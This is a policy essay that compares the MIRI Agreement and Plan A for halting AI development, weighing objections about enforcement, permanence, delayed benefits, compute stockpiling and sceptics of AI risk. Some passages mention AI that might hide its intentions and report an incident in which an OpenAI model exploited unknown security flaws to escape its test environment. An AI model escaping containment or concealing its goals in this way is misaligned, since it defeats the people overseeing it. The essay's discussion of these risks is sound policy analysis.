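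The pause would also get harder to enforce over time. Barnett calculated that 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train human-level AI, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power. MIRI later chose the same figure as its ceiling. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million, and the price had long been halving every two to three years. If a ban on chip technology raised the price to eleven times its old level, halving at that rate would cancel the increase in roughly 7 to 10 years. Better algorithms would cut the cost further, and researchers can discover them in small experiments that are hard to police. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

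Barnett also doubts that a temporary pause would stay temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Some pauses do end quickly, as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research did. But nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, especially one that might hide its intentions, so officials could always find a reason to wait. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

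Scher and colleagues' general reply that continued development threatens liberty more than a halt would also applies here. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give governments time to prevent that. The MIRI Agreement would also slow the trends behind Barnett's calculation, because it restricts research on chips and algorithms. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project instead says that Plan A's deal would not create a global central planner.

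These replies are persuasive if superintelligence is close. Barnett agrees that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thinks the evidence for such a catastrophe is too weak. The replies do less to show that a halt would end. Restricting research slows the fall in costs, but it requires monitoring people, which Barnett fears. Another possible reply is that governments would abandon a halt before they accepted a police state. If so, tyranny is less likely because the halt is less likely to last.

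### The conditions for lifting restrictions

Clear conditions for ending the halt would be a more direct answer to Barnett. Scher and colleagues suggest four: a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of success behind it, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power. The treaty's articles do not include these suggestions, which appear in the accompanying report.

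Plan A has no fixed test either, though in its story people hand control to superintelligent systems in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, says in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that developers should first scale quickly to AI as capable as top human experts, and only then pause while that AI transforms the world.

| | MIRI Agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| AI during the wait | Today's models stay in use; new training stays below the ceiling | Reaches the level of top human experts before the pause |
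| Expected length | Possibly decades | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the story |
| Evidence needed | Years of successful alignment research and a consensus that it works | Safety arguments that governments accept |
| Who decides | The United States and China together | The governments in the deal, by no settled procedure |
| If they disagree | The halt continues | Unclear |

People who fear a permanent halt will find Plan A less alarming, while those who fear that a halt would end too early will prefer the MIRI Agreement. All members would meet every three years to review MIRI's treaty, but only the Executive Council could amend it. A clause that ended the halt unless members renewed it would answer Barnett better, but it would also let the halt lapse during a political quarrel, even if superintelligence was still dangerous.

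A halt might also make MIRI's conditions impossible to meet. Belrose argues that researchers learn to make AI safe by testing ideas on capable systems and correcting what goes wrong. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no such systems and worked mostly on theory. Belrose considers the results poor, and says MIRI has admitted that its own efforts failed. A halt might put researchers back in that position. This argument is weaker now than in 2023, when Belrose expected a pause to confine researchers to models like GPT-4. A halt that began now would leave them much stronger systems to study, though not the superintelligent ones that their methods would eventually have to control.

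Plan A would use expert-level AI to help with the research. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks people working with such AI would probably reach wrong answers and continue anyway. Scher and colleagues also reject this approach because early systems might be neither trustworthy nor clever enough. In the plan's scenario, reliable lie detectors for AI exist by 2037, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. Without them, governments would have to approve the next step with less evidence or keep extending the pause.

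### Delayed medicine and growth

Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the drawbacks of their treaty. This loss would most harm people who are old or seriously ill, because they might die before a delayed treatment arrived. A development fund could make up for some lost growth, but it could not compensate someone who had died.

A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. Suppose more advanced AI would prevent a share s of those deaths, and a halt delays it by T years. The delay then costs 60 million × s × T lives. Dividing by 8 billion gives the reduction in extinction risk that would save as many living people:

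| Delay | Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost to the delay | Matching cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| 10 years | 50% | 300 million | 3.75 points |
| 30 years | 10% | 180 million | 2.25 points |
| 30 years | 50% | 900 million | 11.25 points |

If the risk of extinction is 10%, a ten-year halt that halved that risk would save more people alive today than would die because of the delay, in every case above. A thirty-year halt would not, if AI could prevent half of all deaths. The calculation understates the case for a halt in some ways, since it assumes that treatments would arrive immediately and reach everyone, and it ignores future generations. But it also leaves out the growth that people would miss during a halt.

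Counting future generations greatly changes the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued two decades ago that lowering existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years, because so many people might live later. Barnett objects that this treats people alive today as replaceable. It also assumes that a society held back for so long would still build an equally good future. Barnett notes that, in work by the economist Chad Jones, those who give more weight to living people may accept a surprisingly high risk to get advanced AI sooner.

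Existing AI would reduce the loss from a halt, since MIRI's treaty would leave it in use and the models of 2026 can already do difficult technical work. In the Hugging Face incident, as 80,000 Hours describes it, an OpenAI model used previously unknown security flaws to break out of its test environment. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws. A commenter under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* thinks that language models can match or exceed the best people at any sufficiently specific skill, given a reasonable number of practice tasks. The treaty would allow some training of this kind, and Scher and colleagues expect that new prompting methods could also improve old models' results.

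The ceiling would still affect science. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, so it would have needed no approval. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At six operations per parameter per letter, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the ceiling. Biologists who wanted to build its successor would need an exemption.

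Plan A would sacrifice less in this respect. Its scenario includes explosive economic growth in the 2030s, with Americans receiving part of the gains as a dividend. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor. That growth would answer much of the objection if it arrived, though even Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the plan, finds its economic forecasts too optimistic. Advocates of a strict halt can fairly say that people would keep most of what AI does now, but not what further development would have brought, so they have to justify that loss by pointing to the danger.

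### What happens if a pause breaks down

As Belrose warned in 2023, a pause can make the danger worse if countries keep gathering the means to build superintelligence during it. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies the argument to Plan A. The plan aims to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. It would hold back algorithms from about 2030 but let companies keep adding chips. Forethought compares those chips to dry tinder stacked up inside a city after a fire is stopped at the gates. Using the plan's projections, it calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much AI computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times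 as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion in 2033 would therefore be 5 × 5, or 25, times as fast, and one in 2040 about 600 times as fast.

Companies would also publish algorithms that governments considered too dangerous to use, and a cheating country could adopt them all at once. A government that suspected its rival of planning this might break the deal first.

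A commenter under the post objects that more chips cannot speed up everything. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers have to wait a week. Suppose a tenth of the work in a one-year explosion cannot go any faster. The stored computing power then makes much less difference:

| When the deal breaks down | Length by Forethought's reasoning | Length if a tenth of the work cannot speed up |
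|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 37 days |

The tenth is only an illustration, but in this example nearly all of the acceleration happens by 2033. Five or seven weeks would give other governments some time to respond, though far less than a year.

Plan A relies on the threat of mutual compute destruction to prevent such a breakdown, but Forethought doubts that either power would carry it out. The fear of retaliation that stops both sides from attacking in a nuclear standoff could here stop the victim from punishing the cheat. To prevent quick rebuilding, both powers would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false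 alarm could then ruin both economies.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter replied that good enough verification of computing would solve most of these problems. The AI Futures Project argued, in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, that a secret project using illegal chips would struggle to stay undetected. Both replies are about detecting violations, and neither gives a government a reason to wreck its own economy once it has found one.

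Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite of Plan A, which would mean adding no more chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built. One reader thought this approach would be worse because algorithmic progress is less predictable and harder to control.

If the deal broke down, the United States would also have a smaller lead over China. Forethought, using figures from the plan, puts American computing power at ten times China's before the deal and less than twice China's in 2040. Americans who worry about losing a race to China could see this as a reason to reject the deal, however well its verification protected privacy.

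The MIRI Agreement would let less potential for rapid progress build up, because it restricts chip production and research as well as training. But existing chips would remain. A government that seized 100,000 H100s from a monitored data centre and ran them at 40% of capacity could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the agreement's ceiling, in 29 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hope that verification and enforcement would stop such a government in time. They estimate that if countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Dismantling the chips would answer the dry-tinder argument better, but it would also take away much of today's AI, which makes a halt easier to bear.

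### Critics who deny the danger

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has for years dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. He doesn't think today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He also argues that intelligent machines would not automatically want power, and that engineers can make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. Someone who holds these views can approve of a chip that protects privacy during verification and still see no need for the treaty being verified.

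Others doubt the danger for different reasons. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Ramez Naam says AI has steeply diminishing returns, which make a sudden explosion of ability unlikely. The journalist Timothy B. Lee sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those, like himself, who don't. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, slowing it would make the world worse for no reason. Mowshowitz thinks these critics are wrong about superintelligence but accepts that anyone who shares their view should oppose Plan A.

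Privacy protections and payments can lower the cost of a halt, but they can't persuade every critic because they don't change how likely a critic thinks a catastrophe is. Let p be the chance that unrestricted AI causes a catastrophe, r the share of that risk a halt would remove, and C the cost of the halt as a fraction of what the catastrophe would destroy. The halt is worthwhile only if p × r is greater than C. If it removes half the risk and costs 2%, p must be above 4%. If privacy technology and development funds cut the cost to 1%, the threshold falls to 2%, and a critic who puts p at 3% should change sides. For a critic who puts p at 0.01%, the cost would have to fall below 0.005%.

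Advocates reply that supporting a halt does not require certainty about the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That result should trouble anyone who is undecided, but most respondents gave a lower figure or none, so a confident sceptic's view is not unusual. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that a slowdown could be worthwhile even if AI never took over, because AI might concentrate power in a few hands. This gives some sceptics a reason to support a halt, but only if they fear companies with advanced AI more than governments with the power to forbid it.

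The proof that would convince LeCun might come too late to be useful, because advocates want to halt AI development before anyone builds a system that could prove them right. The Hugging Face incident makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as fiction, but it did not show that a more capable model would be unstoppable. Vitalik Buterin's proposal to agree on warning signs in advance is meant to address the timing problem. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because developers have already passed points that people once considered obvious warning signs.

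The disagreement would continue after governments signed a treaty. A fund might persuade a doubtful government to join, but membership could later require it to accept an air strike on a neighbour or, under Plan A, to sacrifice its own data centres. A government that had joined for the money would have little reason to do either. Forethought points out that Plan A's deterrent works only while both powers remain convinced of the danger, and that a change of president could end that conviction.
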